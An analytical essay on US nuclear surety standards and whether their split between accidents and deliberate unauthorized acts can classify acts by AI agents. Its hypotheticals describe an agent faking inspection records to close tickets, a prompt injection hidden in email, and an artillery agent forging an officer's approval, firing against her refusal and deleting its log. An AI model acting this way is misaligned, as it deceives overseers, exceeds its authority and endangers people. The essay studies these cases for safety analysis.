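# Accidents and deliberate unauthorized use when the actor is an AI agent

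## The four nuclear surety standards and the AI agents compared with them

Nuclear surety is the United States government's term for the safety, security and control measures that keep its nuclear weapons from detonating accidentally, going missing or being used without authority. In *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, the Department of Defense says that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. These requirements conflict, because making a weapon's lock harder to open reduces the risk of unauthorized use but increases the risk that authorized use will fail.

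The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, designs, builds and dismantles nuclear weapons, while the military has custody of a weapon for most of its life. Each has its own surety rules. The military's are based on four standards, which deal with accidents, deliberate unauthorized acts, inadvertent acts, and unauthorized access or actions.

Those categories date from 1960, and they suit a world in which equipment fails and people make mistakes or turn traitor. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and permissions that somebody has given it. It is software, like some equipment, but it also chooses its next step, holds passwords and takes instructions, as an operator does. The same act by an agent can look like a malfunction, a betrayal or a break-in, depending on what caused it.

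### The standards as reissued in December 2024

The current text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that took effect on 17 December 2024. Put plainly, the department sets out to prevent four things:

1. A nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident or incident, or from a weapon that a crew has jettisoned.
2. Deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
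3. Inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones.
4. Unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launching or release.

Several of these words have narrow meanings. Pre-arming sets up a weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence that ends in a nuclear detonation. Arming readies it so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system. Releasing means that a bomb or missile leaves the aircraft for its intended use, while jettisoning means that a crew drops an unarmed weapon in an emergency. The department uses "incident" only for intentional attempts at damage, theft or misuse in which it suspects an adversary, a criminal or a terrorist. The second and third standards list the same four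 actions and differ only in the words "deliberate" and "inadvertent".

The first three standards are old. *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the Department of Defense's announcement of the new text, quotes department official Deborah Rosenblum as saying that the standards "have not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960". The department issued the new text now because modernization is making Cold War weapon systems increasingly dependent on digital technology, which brings new vulnerabilities.

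The fourth standard is the one that changed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which holds the detailed procedures, asked only for "adequate security of nuclear weapons" under that standard and referred the reader to a separate security directive. As the manual described it, that directive covered only locks, fences, guard forces, response forces and rules on who may come in. The department has separate cybersecurity rules that apply to someone who tampers with a weapon system over a network, but the surety standard did not mention such tampering.

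The new wording is a clear improvement for addressing software risks. The Department of Defense's definition of "digital means" includes any method of logical access to information technology, operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) or the interfaces between them, including firmware. An AI agent working through a network account easily fits this definition.

The rest of the sentence fits less well. The department still defines "access" as close proximity to a weapon, near enough to tamper with it or damage it, and "unauthorized access" as close *physical* proximity. Read literally, this means a remote login is not unauthorized access and can be covered only by "unauthorized actions". The physical definition looks like a leftover from the older text more than a considered choice, because "digital means" would otherwise add little to the first half of the phrase.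 Still, an agent has no body, so the fourth standard applies to one almost entirely through the word "actions".

An unauthorized act also now counts only if it may lead to loss of the weapon or to its unauthorized arming or use. This leaves out sabotage that makes a weapon unable to work, although the 2014 manual includes preventing damage and sabotage among the objectives of security. The gap may matter little in practice, because other security rules still cover sabotage and the department's definition of surety includes keeping weapons effective. It would matter, however, in deciding whether the standards cover an agent that quietly corrupts a maintenance file.

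### A change that waits on other documents

The changes to the standards did not take effect on the day of publication. Under a condition set by the Department of Defense, the existing rules stay in force until the department has published implementing rules and the military services have revised theirs.

On 11 July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the 2014 manual as current, with its last change dated May 2021. The Nuclear Weapon Security Manual, whose contents are classified, was dated May 2022, and the manual on the reliability of nuclear personnel had last changed that same month. All three are older than the new standard.

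The Air Force has partly adopted the 2024 instruction. In January 2026, the Department of the Air Force issued *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a five-page policy directive that implements both that instruction and the 2014 manual. The directive does not restate the four standards, so a reader cannot tell from it which version of the fourth applies. A lower-level Air Force instruction, *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023), lists all four with the old "adequate security" wording. That instruction guides the groups that judge whether a weapon system meets the standards.

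The software criteria are in a similar state. In 2025, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center described a rewrite of the service's nuclear software manual in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* and expected publication "later this year". A copy of the manual from 13 July 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), was still the 2020 edition with a change from August 2022.

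As a matter of policy, the fourth U.S. standard covers digital acts, but as of July 2026 the public implementing rules had not been updated to match. Classified rules may already have been updated. Judging by the public evidence, however, anyone who certifies equipment today works with the older text.

### What "prevent", "positive measures" and "certification" mean

All four standards use the word "prevent", which is weaker than it sounds. The Department of Defense's glossary defines it as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, with no absolute assurance that the event will not occur. A page earlier, surety is defined much more strongly, as measures that "ensure there will be no" incidents or unauthorized detonations. The standards should be read in the weaker sense, because "prevent" is the word they use.

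The Department of Energy reached the same position in a different way. Its order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, approved on 5 August 2026, keeps the strong sense of "prevent" but concedes that the word implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed". The order still requires prevention to remain a primary goal.

Prevention depends on positive measures, which are design features, safeguards and procedures that exist expressly to ensure safety, security and control. One example is a coded lock inside a warhead. Another is the rule that at least two authorized people must be present during any operation with a weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorized step by the other. The Department of Defense applies these measures in layers, so that no single failure is likely to be enough to cause an accident or unauthorized use, and accepts that even all the layers together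 give only "acceptable assurance". For its own work with nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy requires at least two independent measures against every credible scenario that leads to an unintended detonation.

Layered safeguards work only to the extent that the layers are independent. For example, two guards who take orders from the same dishonest sergeant are closer to one safeguard than two. This is an old concern in nuclear work, and it becomes important again when a single program might operate in several layers at once.

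The Department of Defense defines certification as a determination by the responsible military department that procedures, personnel, equipment, software, facilities and organizations can safely perform their assigned nuclear functions. All of these must be certified before taking part in nuclear weapon operations.

The certification process depends on what is being certified. According to the Department of Defense's 2014 manual, people qualify through training, a test of technical skill and a reliability program that reviews their background, health and conduct. Units and facilities must pass a technical inspection, normally at least every 24 months. For a weapon system, the program manager assembles the safety evidence, independent analysts check it against the design criteria, and the military department decides whether to certify the system. Software that supports the weapons goes through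 much the same steps, and the department can send the package back for more work.

Equipment certification is meant to ensure that the equipment does not expose the weapon to abnormal conditions, inadvertently send it unintended signals, or help anyone send it unauthorized ones. The second requirement concerns accidents and the third concerns misuse. After any modification that could degrade surety, the equipment must be certified again before it is used with an operational weapon.

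This system thoroughly covers whatever the military deliberately brings into nuclear operations. It does less about a program that nobody assigned to nuclear work and that reaches a nuclear system through another network. The security rules are responsible for keeping such a program out, as is the fourth standard once the new wording takes effect.

### What an AI agent is, and two ways it can go wrong

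A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to its input. On its own, it can only write text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to a second program that can carry out actions. The second program sends the model a goal and a list of tools for tasks such as searching files, running commands or sending messages. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools, and the program carries out the request and sends back the result. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or something stops it, which may take three steps or several thousand.

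The same model may be harmless with permission to read only a single folder and dangerous with an administrator's password. Developers choose the goal, tools and limits, and the model generates the individual steps as it runs.

A misaligned agent acts against what its developers or operators want because of its own learned aims or habits. Suppose a depot uses an agent to clear a backlog of maintenance records, and the model received higher scores in training whenever it closed a ticket. When the agent finds that no one has carried out an inspection, it fills in a plausible result and closes the ticket. The operators wanted the inspection done, but the agent did what its training had rewarded, without any outside interference or broken code in the usual sense.

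A manipulated agent goes wrong because of input from an outsider. Suppose the same agent also reads email from suppliers, and one message contains a line in white type on a white background telling any AI system that reads it to mark a certain batch of parts as inspected. A human clerk would not see the line, but the model receives it as ordinary text, mixed in with its real instructions, and may act on it.

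In both cases, a program with permission to write to the depot's records enters a false inspection record through a valid account. An ordinary bug could produce the same entry. A reader cannot tell from the record alone which of the three happened, and may have trouble even with the agent's full log, because a model's stated reasons do not always reflect what caused its behavior.

On 9 December 2024, eight days before the new surety instruction took effect, the US Department of Defense issued a separate manual on operational and live-fire testing of "Artificial Intelligence-Enabled and Autonomous Systems". The surety instruction does not mention artificial intelligence. Its closest phrase is "emerging and disruptive technologies", which the department groups with cyber and supply chain threats. A senior official must monitor these threats, and the services' reports on them feed into the annual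 surety reports to the President or Congress. The surety program therefore treats new technology mainly as an outside threat. If it covered an AI agent run by the military itself, it would do so as software to be certified.

In a hypothetical case closer to a weapon than the false entry, an agent with a valid account on a support network sends, without approval, a command that is one step toward readying a weapon. The command would still be far from causing a detonation, because the coded locks and the two-person rule would remain in place, but the standards exist to prevent such acts. If a software fault produced the command, the third standard seems to apply. If the agent's own learned aims produced it, the second might apply, provided that a program can act deliberately. If a stranger planted the instruction in a document, the case resembles a digital intrusion and points to the fourth.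 The command and the danger to the weapon are the same in all three cases, so it is unclear which standard governs an unauthorized act by an agent.

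## How nuclear surety separates accidents from deliberate acts

Only intent separates the second surety standard from the third. That difference determines which study analysts carry out on a weapon system, whether they estimate a failure rate or look for a way around the safeguards, and how widely they may share their findings. Engineers and strategists made this distinction in the late 1950s and early 1960s, while the United States was changing how it built and stored its nuclear weapons.

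### Sorting hazards by cause

According to *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by the weapons laboratory operator Sandia Corporation, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon in peacetime until the mid-1950s. A fire or a fall could set off the conventional explosive but could not produce a nuclear yield. Designers then began sealing the material permanently inside the weapon, and commanders began keeping many weapons ready for use within minutes. From then on, peacetime safety depended on the weapon's design and on the people around it.

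In early 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the risk of an accidental detonation, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Iklé, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that then worked for the Air Force, was more worried. That October, his *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more sensors that would keep a weapon from firing unless its surroundings matched an authorized use. These remedies roughly fit the two dangers in the title. A lock keeps a person without the code from using the weapon, and a sensor that waits for the acceleration of flight keeps a weapon that has fallen off a truck from detonating.

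In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé later recalled that before 1957 the weapons had no safety locks and one airman alone could have set one off. He adds that deterrence cannot prevent an accident or "dissuade a madman".

Sandia Corporation sorted the hazards into four groups in 1961:

1. Spontaneous equipment malfunctions. A part fails on its own, or two circuits that are each safe combine into an unsafe one. In 1952, a fault in an aircraft's release mechanism dropped a weapon in Alaska.
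2. Malfunctions caused by the environment, such as fire, shock, crushing or stray radio energy.
3. Accidental human actions. Someone connects the wrong cable or brushes against a switch. In 1957, a crew member on a B-36 bomber in New Mexico touched an exposed release cable, and the conventional explosive in the falling bomb went off.
4. Deliberate unauthorized human actions. Sandia Corporation included sabotage, psychotic acts and the seizure of weapons stationed with allied forces, and also crews who use a weapon because local intelligence has misled them.

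The first two groups concern equipment and the last two concern people. Accidental and deliberate human actions differ only in intent, but intent changes which safeguards work. To prevent mistakes, the military relied on seals and safety wires on critical switches, strict maintenance rules and checks that need more than one person. In 1961 it had little else to prevent deliberate misuse. Sandia Corporation warned that these measures were not necessarily as effective for that purpose, because the person wants the weapon to detonate. Such a person would break a seal that makes a careless technician stop and think.

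Safeguards against deliberate acts protect against accidents better than accident safeguards protect against deliberate acts. Sandia Corporation recommended coded switches and tamper-resistant cases to stop deliberate acts, and expected them to stop accidental ones too.

A safeguard against mistakes can even help someone who means harm. William Stevens, the Sandia engineer who finished the 1961 report, describes one such case from the 1980s in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C [safety, security and control] at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). The Army planned to rehearse Pershing II missile launches with a computerized countdown that stopped one second before takeoff. According to the National Security Archive's (2022) summary of his account, the exercises were meant to prevent human error, but Stevens thought they made a deliberate launch easier and formally dissented. An Army captain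 found the solution, a safety device in the missile's first stage that only a coded signal could operate.

### What counts as deliberate

In its 2024 instruction, the Department of Defense defines "deliberate unauthorized use" in two parts. The first covers any consequence of "deliberate malevolent acts", such as a nuclear detonation that the President has not authorized, a violent reaction of the high explosive that could lead to one, or the theft of nuclear explosives.

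The second part applies to nuclear weapon systems. A system includes the weapon and its delivery vehicle, support equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel. In this part, the term means the loss of a weapon, or any intentional pre-arming, arming, launch, release or yield that proper command authority has not approved.

The two parts of the definition differ on someone who means well but exceeds orders. Suppose a bomber crew loses radio contact, sees a flash on the horizon and concludes that war has begun. The crew arms its weapon without an order, believing that its country would want this. The first part does not apply, even if the bomb later detonates over a city, because the crew had no malevolent intent. Under the second part, the crew has committed deliberate unauthorized use as soon as it arms the weapon.

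The second part is the better guide. It agrees with the standard on deliberate acts, which requires a proper order and does not mention motive. It also agrees with Sandia Corporation's 1961 classification, which counted a crew misled by bad intelligence, or by a nearby nuclear accident, among the deliberate hazards. The word "malevolent" fits a thief or a saboteur, who can do great harm without arming anything. The Department of Energy uses the term "nuclear explosives" for its own work, so the first part may have come from there.

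The second part also has a flaw, surely a drafting error. Because "intentional" comes after "loss", a literal reader could count a weapon that sinks with its ship as deliberate unauthorized use.

The department now uses "incident" only for intentional acts involving nuclear weapons, so this term also depends on the actor's purpose. But a definition that Sandia Corporation reprinted in 1961 described an incident as an *unexpected* event, less serious than an accident, and included assembly errors, faulty equipment and acts of God. The word therefore refers to different kinds of events in old and new reports.

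It is unclear whether the loyal bomber crew has caused an incident. The crew acted intentionally, but the department would also need to suspect an adversary, a criminal or a terrorist. Disobeying orders may well be a crime, though not the kind the definition brings to mind. The classification matters because, after an incident, a senior Pentagon official must direct a review, as necessary, of how the military handles its weapons.

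Investigators may also have to classify an event before they know what happened. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* deals with a detonation that an enemy stages to look like an American accident.

Intent matters least under the first standard, which forbids a nuclear yield in both accidents and incidents. If the explosive around the nuclear material goes off at a single point, the weapon should not produce a nuclear yield, whether a truck fire or a terrorist's charge set off the explosive.

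### Three analyses for three standards

The separation is clearest in analysts' methods. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of an earlier edition of the safety manual, describes three methods and assigns each to particular standards. The current manual keeps two of them.

| Analysis | Main question | Standards it served in 1996 | In the current manual |
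|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | How often do accidents happen, and how bad are they? | First and third | No longer a separate method |
| Unauthorized launch analysis | How could a person defeat the safeguards on purpose? | Second | Kept, for the second standard |
| Inadvertent launch analysis | How could a launch happen that nobody intended? | Third | Kept, for the third standard |

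A probabilistic risk assessment combines the frequency of accidents, their severity, the chance that people are exposed and the likely effects. Analysts use the result to find where an extra safeguard would reduce the risk most.

An analysis of inadvertent launch usually starts with a fault tree. The analyst writes down the unwanted event, such as a missile launch that nobody ordered, and works backward through every combination of failed parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The analyst then assigns a likelihood to each branch where good figures exist. Sandia began using the technique between 1964 and 1966, according to the dates in Stevens.

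An unauthorized launch analysis examines the design for weaknesses that a person could exploit. In 1996, the Department of Defense defined "unauthorized launch" for this purpose as a deliberate launch or release, other than jettisoning, before an emergency war order. An accidental launch is also unauthorized in the ordinary sense, but this definition excludes it.

A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch it by tampering with the metal shields around certain launch circuits, as the National Security Archive recounts. No part had to fail, so a study of only how often the shields broke would have missed the problem. The Navy proposed a correction that two officials outside the Navy judged insufficient, and it eventually had to change hardware and procedures across the fleet at a cost of millions of dollars.

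The department restricts reports on unauthorized launch to people with a strict need to know, but in the same chapter it places no such limit on reports about inadvertent launch. A list of ways to arm a weapon on purpose could help someone who wants to do so, whereas knowing that a connector is corroding does not speed up the corrosion.

In its current manual, the Department of Defense describes probabilistic risk assessment as something its safety assessments did "historically". The manual's list of methods replaces it with the special safety assessment, a narrow study of one issue that is not tied to any one standard. The inadvertent launch analysis still uses probabilistic techniques.

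The department has also loosened the wording. It now describes both launch analyses together as covering technical malfunctions, natural events, human errors and malicious acts, and its description of the unauthorized launch analysis no longer defines such a launch as deliberate. The two studies remain separate despite these changes, because each still supplies evidence for its own standard and only the unauthorized launch analysis is meant to expose vulnerabilities.

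Neither edition assigns any of these methods to the fourth standard, which the department left to its security rules. The public manual does not yet specify which analysis should cover the digital actions that the 2024 wording added.

### The numbers and what they leave out

By 1957, the military was looking for an acceptable probability of accidental detonation. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) started from an earlier Army study of the worst American catastrophes of the previous fifty years. The Army analysts had matched each disaster to the nuclear yield that would cause similar deaths and property damage, and reasoned that the nation could survive nuclear accidents about as often as it had survived those disasters. For peacetime, they proposed roughly a tenth of that rate.

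Turning a national rate into a limit for one weapon takes a line of arithmetic. If *a* is the acceptable number of accidents per year, *t* is a weapon's life in years and *n* is the number of weapons, the chance allowed to each weapon over its life is:

P = *a* × *t* / *n*

For example, a country that tolerated one accident in a thousand years, and maintained a stockpile of 10,000 weapons that each served for ten years, could allow each weapon a one-in-a-million chance of an accident over its lifetime. The method treats a nuclear accident like an earthquake or a flood, and the author admitted that it ignored how the public would react.

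The same report contains an early warning about such numbers. Military requirements of the time counted only random component failure, "exclusive of human error". The author called the resulting picture of safety unrealistic because he estimated the risk from component failure at about a tenth of the risk from human error, a ratio he said rested on limited knowledge and educated guesses. The report mentions sabotage but gives no estimate of its risk, apparently because nobody knew how to make one. Designers still needed a target, so the component figure remained their goal.

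Stevens dates the quantitative requirements to March 1968, when Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, set them out in a letter. In the current manual, the Department of Defense gives these limits:

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| Warhead detonates before launch, in normal environments | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| Warhead detonates before launch, in abnormal environments | 1 in a million per exposure or accident |
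| Warhead detonates after launch but before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bomb detonates after the pre-arm signal and endangers its own aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weapon yields more than 4 pounds of TNT equivalent after its explosive goes off at any one point | 1 in a million |

A bomb that has not yet received its pre-arm signal must meet the same two limits on the chance of a nuclear detonation as a warhead before launch. One limit applies in normal environments, which are those the military expects in storage, transport and operations. The other applies in abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, in which nobody expects the weapon to keep working reliably. The normal limit is strict enough that a hypothetical stockpile of 5,000 warheads would have a total chance of at most about five in a million over all their lifetimes. The abnormal limit restricts what a weapon may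 do once an accident has begun, but not how often accidents happen.

A 1961 accident shows why the abnormal limit is hard to meet. In January of that year, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two 4-megaton bombs fell from it. The forces of the breakup pulled the cords that normally start the arming sequence, and one bomb went through most of that sequence on its way down, according to the National Security Archive. The crash resembled an intended release closely enough to get past several safeguards, but a switch still set to "safe" prevented the detonation.

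The limits for a detonation before launch or pre-arming cover only detonations "due to warhead component malfunctions", or the equivalent for bombs, when the weapon receives no input signals other than specified ones, such as those for monitoring and control. They therefore exclude a detonation caused by someone sending the correct signal. A warhead could meet the one-in-a-billion limit and still detonate every time a traitor with the right equipment and code sent that signal.

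The table also shows that the limits loosen as signals arrive. Before the pre-arm signal, the chance that a bomb in normal conditions detonates prematurely must stay below one in a billion over its life. After that signal, the limit that protects the aircraft is one in a thousand. This is reasonable if the signal comes from someone with authority, because the crew now wants the bomb to work. The limit is based on the assumption that the sender has that authority, and other safeguards have to check it.

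### Why a failure rate does not describe a person

Engineers reach failure probabilities such as one in a million by combining independent safeguards. If a fire defeats each of two independent switches once in a thousand times, it defeats both about once in a million times. Sandia Corporation therefore wanted at least two independently derived arming functions in a weapon, and preferred designs that required them to operate in a set order or at the same moment.

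The odds do not multiply in this way when a person intends to arm the weapon. Someone who knows how both switches work will operate one and then the other, so success no longer depends on two unlikely events happening together. The second switch may still slow this person down.

The risk of an accident depends on the average chance of success across the routes to an armed weapon, while the risk from a deliberate attempt depends on the easiest route the person can find. Suppose there are ten routes, nine that succeed once in a million attempts and one that succeeds once in ten. Accidents that hit the routes evenly will arm the weapon about once in a hundred times, but a person who knows the weak route will succeed once in ten. If engineers then make the weak route as hard as the others, the calculated accident rate falls to about one in a million, but the person will start looking for a route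 the engineers missed.

Numbers can still be useful in analyzing deliberate acts. Insurers estimate rates of theft, and the department allows unauthorized launch analyses to be quantitative. But such a rate describes a population under existing conditions, and it can shift as soon as people learn of a new weakness or safeguard.

There is also little data for estimating how likely an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation is. Jason Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that neither has ever happened, although there have been many accidents and close calls. For accidents, engineers can make up for the missing history by testing parts (for example, by putting switches in a fire), modeling crashes and calculating from the results. They can't do the same for deliberate unauthorized use, because they can't run repeated trials of a real traitor with a real weapon.

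Knowledge matters for the same reason. By his account, Stevens's contribution to the 1961 report was to notice that manuals and training explained the weapons so thoroughly that a bad actor could learn from them how to set one off. The report recommended leaving out unnecessary detail. The Department of Defense still follows that reasoning. People with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways to bypass a weapon's protections, may not serve on a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

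The main hardware defense against a deliberate act is the coded lock, or permissive action link. Engineers developed it in the early 1960s to prevent the unauthorized use of weapons stationed overseas. It blocks the circuits that prepare the weapon until someone enters the right code. In the current manual, the Department of Defense says only that such devices "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts, and its 2024 definition of use control covers measures that "prevent or delay" them.

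In 1961, Sandia Corporation described an ideal system in which someone with unlimited information, equipment and skill still could not use a weapon without its code. Its engineers thought this was probably unattainable, so they aimed to require so much time, skill and equipment that an intruder would give up or be delayed long enough for others to intervene. Some weapons also have devices that disable critical components on command or when they detect tampering.

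Designers need to judge a lock of this kind differently from a component, by whether it will hold until the guards arrive. A lock that resists an expert for an hour is valuable if soldiers come in ten minutes, but nearly useless if nobody notices the intruder. Such a lock also does nothing to stop someone who already has the correct code.

### Hardware without purposes, people apart from it

Two assumptions lie beneath this whole scheme: hardware has no purposes, and people who do have purposes are separate from the hardware.

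A switch has no goals, so it does not look for another way to arm the weapon when the first one fails. It may corrode, stick or melt, and engineers can test how often each happens. That is why the one-in-a-billion figure is meaningful and why it makes sense to combine independent safeguards.

Because people are separate from the hardware, a person who wants to misuse a weapon has to reach it or its controls, usually by getting past guards and colleagues, and then do something the equipment was built to resist. The department can test the equipment and screen the people in separate programs, then study how the two interact.

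The assumptions appear more in the vocabulary than in any stated rule. Sandia Corporation wrote of equipment "malfunctions" and human "actions", and in the current manual the coded lock delays "deliberate unauthorized *human* acts". The 2024 definition of deliberate unauthorized use and the second standard omit the word "human", probably because the department thought it too obvious to state.

Human acts have never divided neatly into accidents and deliberate acts. When a technician is exhausted, drunk or mentally ill, it may be hard to say afterward whether an act was a mistake or a choice. An officer may break a rule out of misplaced zeal. Sandia Corporation called human behavior the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. Twenty-five years later, *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) still addressed the problem at a symposium on the medical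 implications of nuclear war.

The program classifies partly by the act rather than the state of mind behind it. Sandia Corporation counted psychotic action as deliberate, although a court might doubt that a psychotic person fully intends anything. That doubt matters little to an engineer, because the person is still trying to make the weapon detonate and will still work around a seal. The overzealous officer's act also counts as deliberate under the weapon-system half of the 2024 definition. Mistakes remain part of the inadvertent launch analysis, which covers human actions as well as failed parts.

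The program also tries to catch doubtful cases before anyone acts. The U.S. Air Force magazine *Nuclear Safety* (1966) told supervisors to make sure people working on weapons were mentally and emotionally capable of the job, since a supervisor who sees them often is best placed to notice a change. The modern personnel reliability program and the two-person rule continue that approach.

Some hardware also requires a second person. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force's strategic bombers once carried a separate "war-peace" switch, so that a second crew member had to "affirm intent" before a release. The switch registered only that another person had moved it, not what that person intended, and the Air Force relied on that person's judgment.

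This approach works reasonably well for people, but two crew members can share the mistaken belief that war has begun, and a supervisor can miss an illness. It also depends on being able to deal with the person and the weapon separately. A commander who takes an unwell technician off duty removes the danger without touching the weapon, because the technician's intentions are not part of it.

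## When an AI agent's act counts as deliberate

The separation between people and hardware doesn't hold for an AI agent, because whatever steers its acts is part of the equipment. A commander can't suspend the agent's habits and keep using the agent. If an agent does something nobody authorized, analysts still have to choose between the standard for deliberate acts and the one for inadvertent acts.

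A hypothetical case with conventional artillery shows how hard that choice is. The nuclear standards would not apply, but the same question arises without the complications of codes and missile procedures.

### One request, five causes

Suppose a battalion uses an agent to handle fire-support requests, the messages in which troops ask artillery to hit a target. The agent reads reports from observers, drafts each request and transmits it once the duty officer approves. One night the artillery battery receives a request to shell a farmhouse. It has the right format and comes from the right account, so the crew fires. Nobody had approved the request, and it could have gone out for any of five reasons:

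1. A software fault. The radio link drops, and when it returns, a bug in the program around the model resends every draft in the queue, including one that the officer had rejected.
2. A misread order. The officer types "don't wait on the farmhouse", meaning that the unit should move on without it. The model processes the message as permission to send the request at once.
3. A learned shortcut. Training strengthened whatever behavior earned a high score, or reward. Fast requests scored well, and the scoring program checked only that the approval field was not empty. When the officer is slow to reply, the agent types her initials into the field and sends the request.
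4. A hidden aim. Training left the model with a strong tendency to protect the unit, whatever its officers decide. The officer has ruled out the farmhouse because a family may be inside. The agent sends the request anyway and deletes the entry from its log.
5. A planted instruction. An enemy hides a line in a document that the agent summarizes, telling it to request fire on the farmhouse. The agent does so.

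The crew sees the same message in all five cases. Under the weapon-system half of the Pentagon's definition, deliberate unauthorized use is an *intentional* act that proper command authority has not approved. Approval is missing in every case, so the classification depends on the word "intentional".

The word "intentional" in the definition is ambiguous. A bombardier who mishears an order and drops a bomb without approval still drops it on purpose. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is deliberate unauthorized use, although most people would call it a mistake. To exclude this case, "intentional" has to cover the lack of approval as well as the act. The main accounts of machine intention disagree on this point.

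### Intention as the reason for an act

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without referring to minds. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one action over another. The test is whether the agent would still have any reason to prefer its action if the outcome were certain to happen whatever it did. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends the growth.

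In symbols, let *A* be what the agent does, *B* an alternative and *U* the agent's expected gain. The agent intends outcome *O* if, for some *B*:

U(*A*) ≤ U(*B*, with *O* guaranteed)

A further condition removes from *O* anything that is not needed for the inequality to hold, which excludes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the payout, because he would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. Means to an end count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on.

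Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intend an outcome that would have occurred whatever it chose. The model therefore did not intend the resending in the software fault, because the model's choices did not affect it. In the other four cases, assuming the agent acted to get the request to the battery, it intended to send the request, because it would have had no reason to do so if the request were certain to arrive anyway.

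The agent did not intend the lack of approval in any of the five cases. An approved strike would have served even the hidden aim just as well, so the officer's refusal plays the same role as Alice's car. This result is awkward for surety because, in the case where the agent most resembles a traitor, it counts as intending the strike but not the breach of orders.

The difficulty is that Ward and colleagues formalize only what lawyers call direct intent, in which the actor wants the outcome. The law also recognizes indirect intent, which covers side effects that the actor foresees as almost certain. Someone who bombs an airliner to collect insurance on the plane indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Surety needs this wider notion. Under it, the misread order is not deliberate, but the hidden aim is, because the officer's refusal was part of the model's input.

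Nobody can directly observe an agent's *U*, so the paper also offers a behavioral test. The tester ensures that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent acts differently. This test provably agrees with the definition based on *U* if the agent picks the best action in every changed situation and departs from its default only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet these conditions exactly.

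Earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun illustrate the test. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put a coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the right end, so it had not been running to collect the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did go after the coin. A tester could check the learned shortcut the same way, by entering the officer's genuine approval in the field before the agent reaches it. If the agent types her initials over it anyway, it is acting out of habit and not to satisfy the approval rule.

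Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Under a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The paper offers two explanations. The model may not have recognized that the text was about C-4 until the user named it, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or the name may have shifted its priority from helpfulness toward caution, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The two replies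 are not enough to determine which explanation is right. The trials were illustrations, with no repeated runs or measured error rate.

### Law without machine intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue from the premise that today's AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. If liability required intention, people could escape it by handing the work to a program. Ayres and Balkin would avoid asking whether an agent actually had an intention by extending two approaches that courts already use for people and companies. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its acts, or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

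Some legal requirements to prove a person's mental state exist to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online-threats case to show that the defendant had some understanding that his statements were threatening, because a looser rule would deter other people from lawful speech. A program has no political liberty, and fear of prosecution does not silence it, so this reason for examining the actor's mental state does not apply.

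In the farmhouse case, the approach raises questions about people's choices that investigators could answer. Did anyone test what the program does after a lost connection? Why could the agent fill in the approval field, and who let it delete its own log? Why did text from an enemy document reach a model that can transmit requests?

But liability mostly works by making people pay after harm, which encourages care the next time, and a surety program has to prevent the first event. If all five cases are called poor design, an analyst also has no guidance on whether to estimate how often the resending bug occurs or to search for what a capable adversary inside the software could do.

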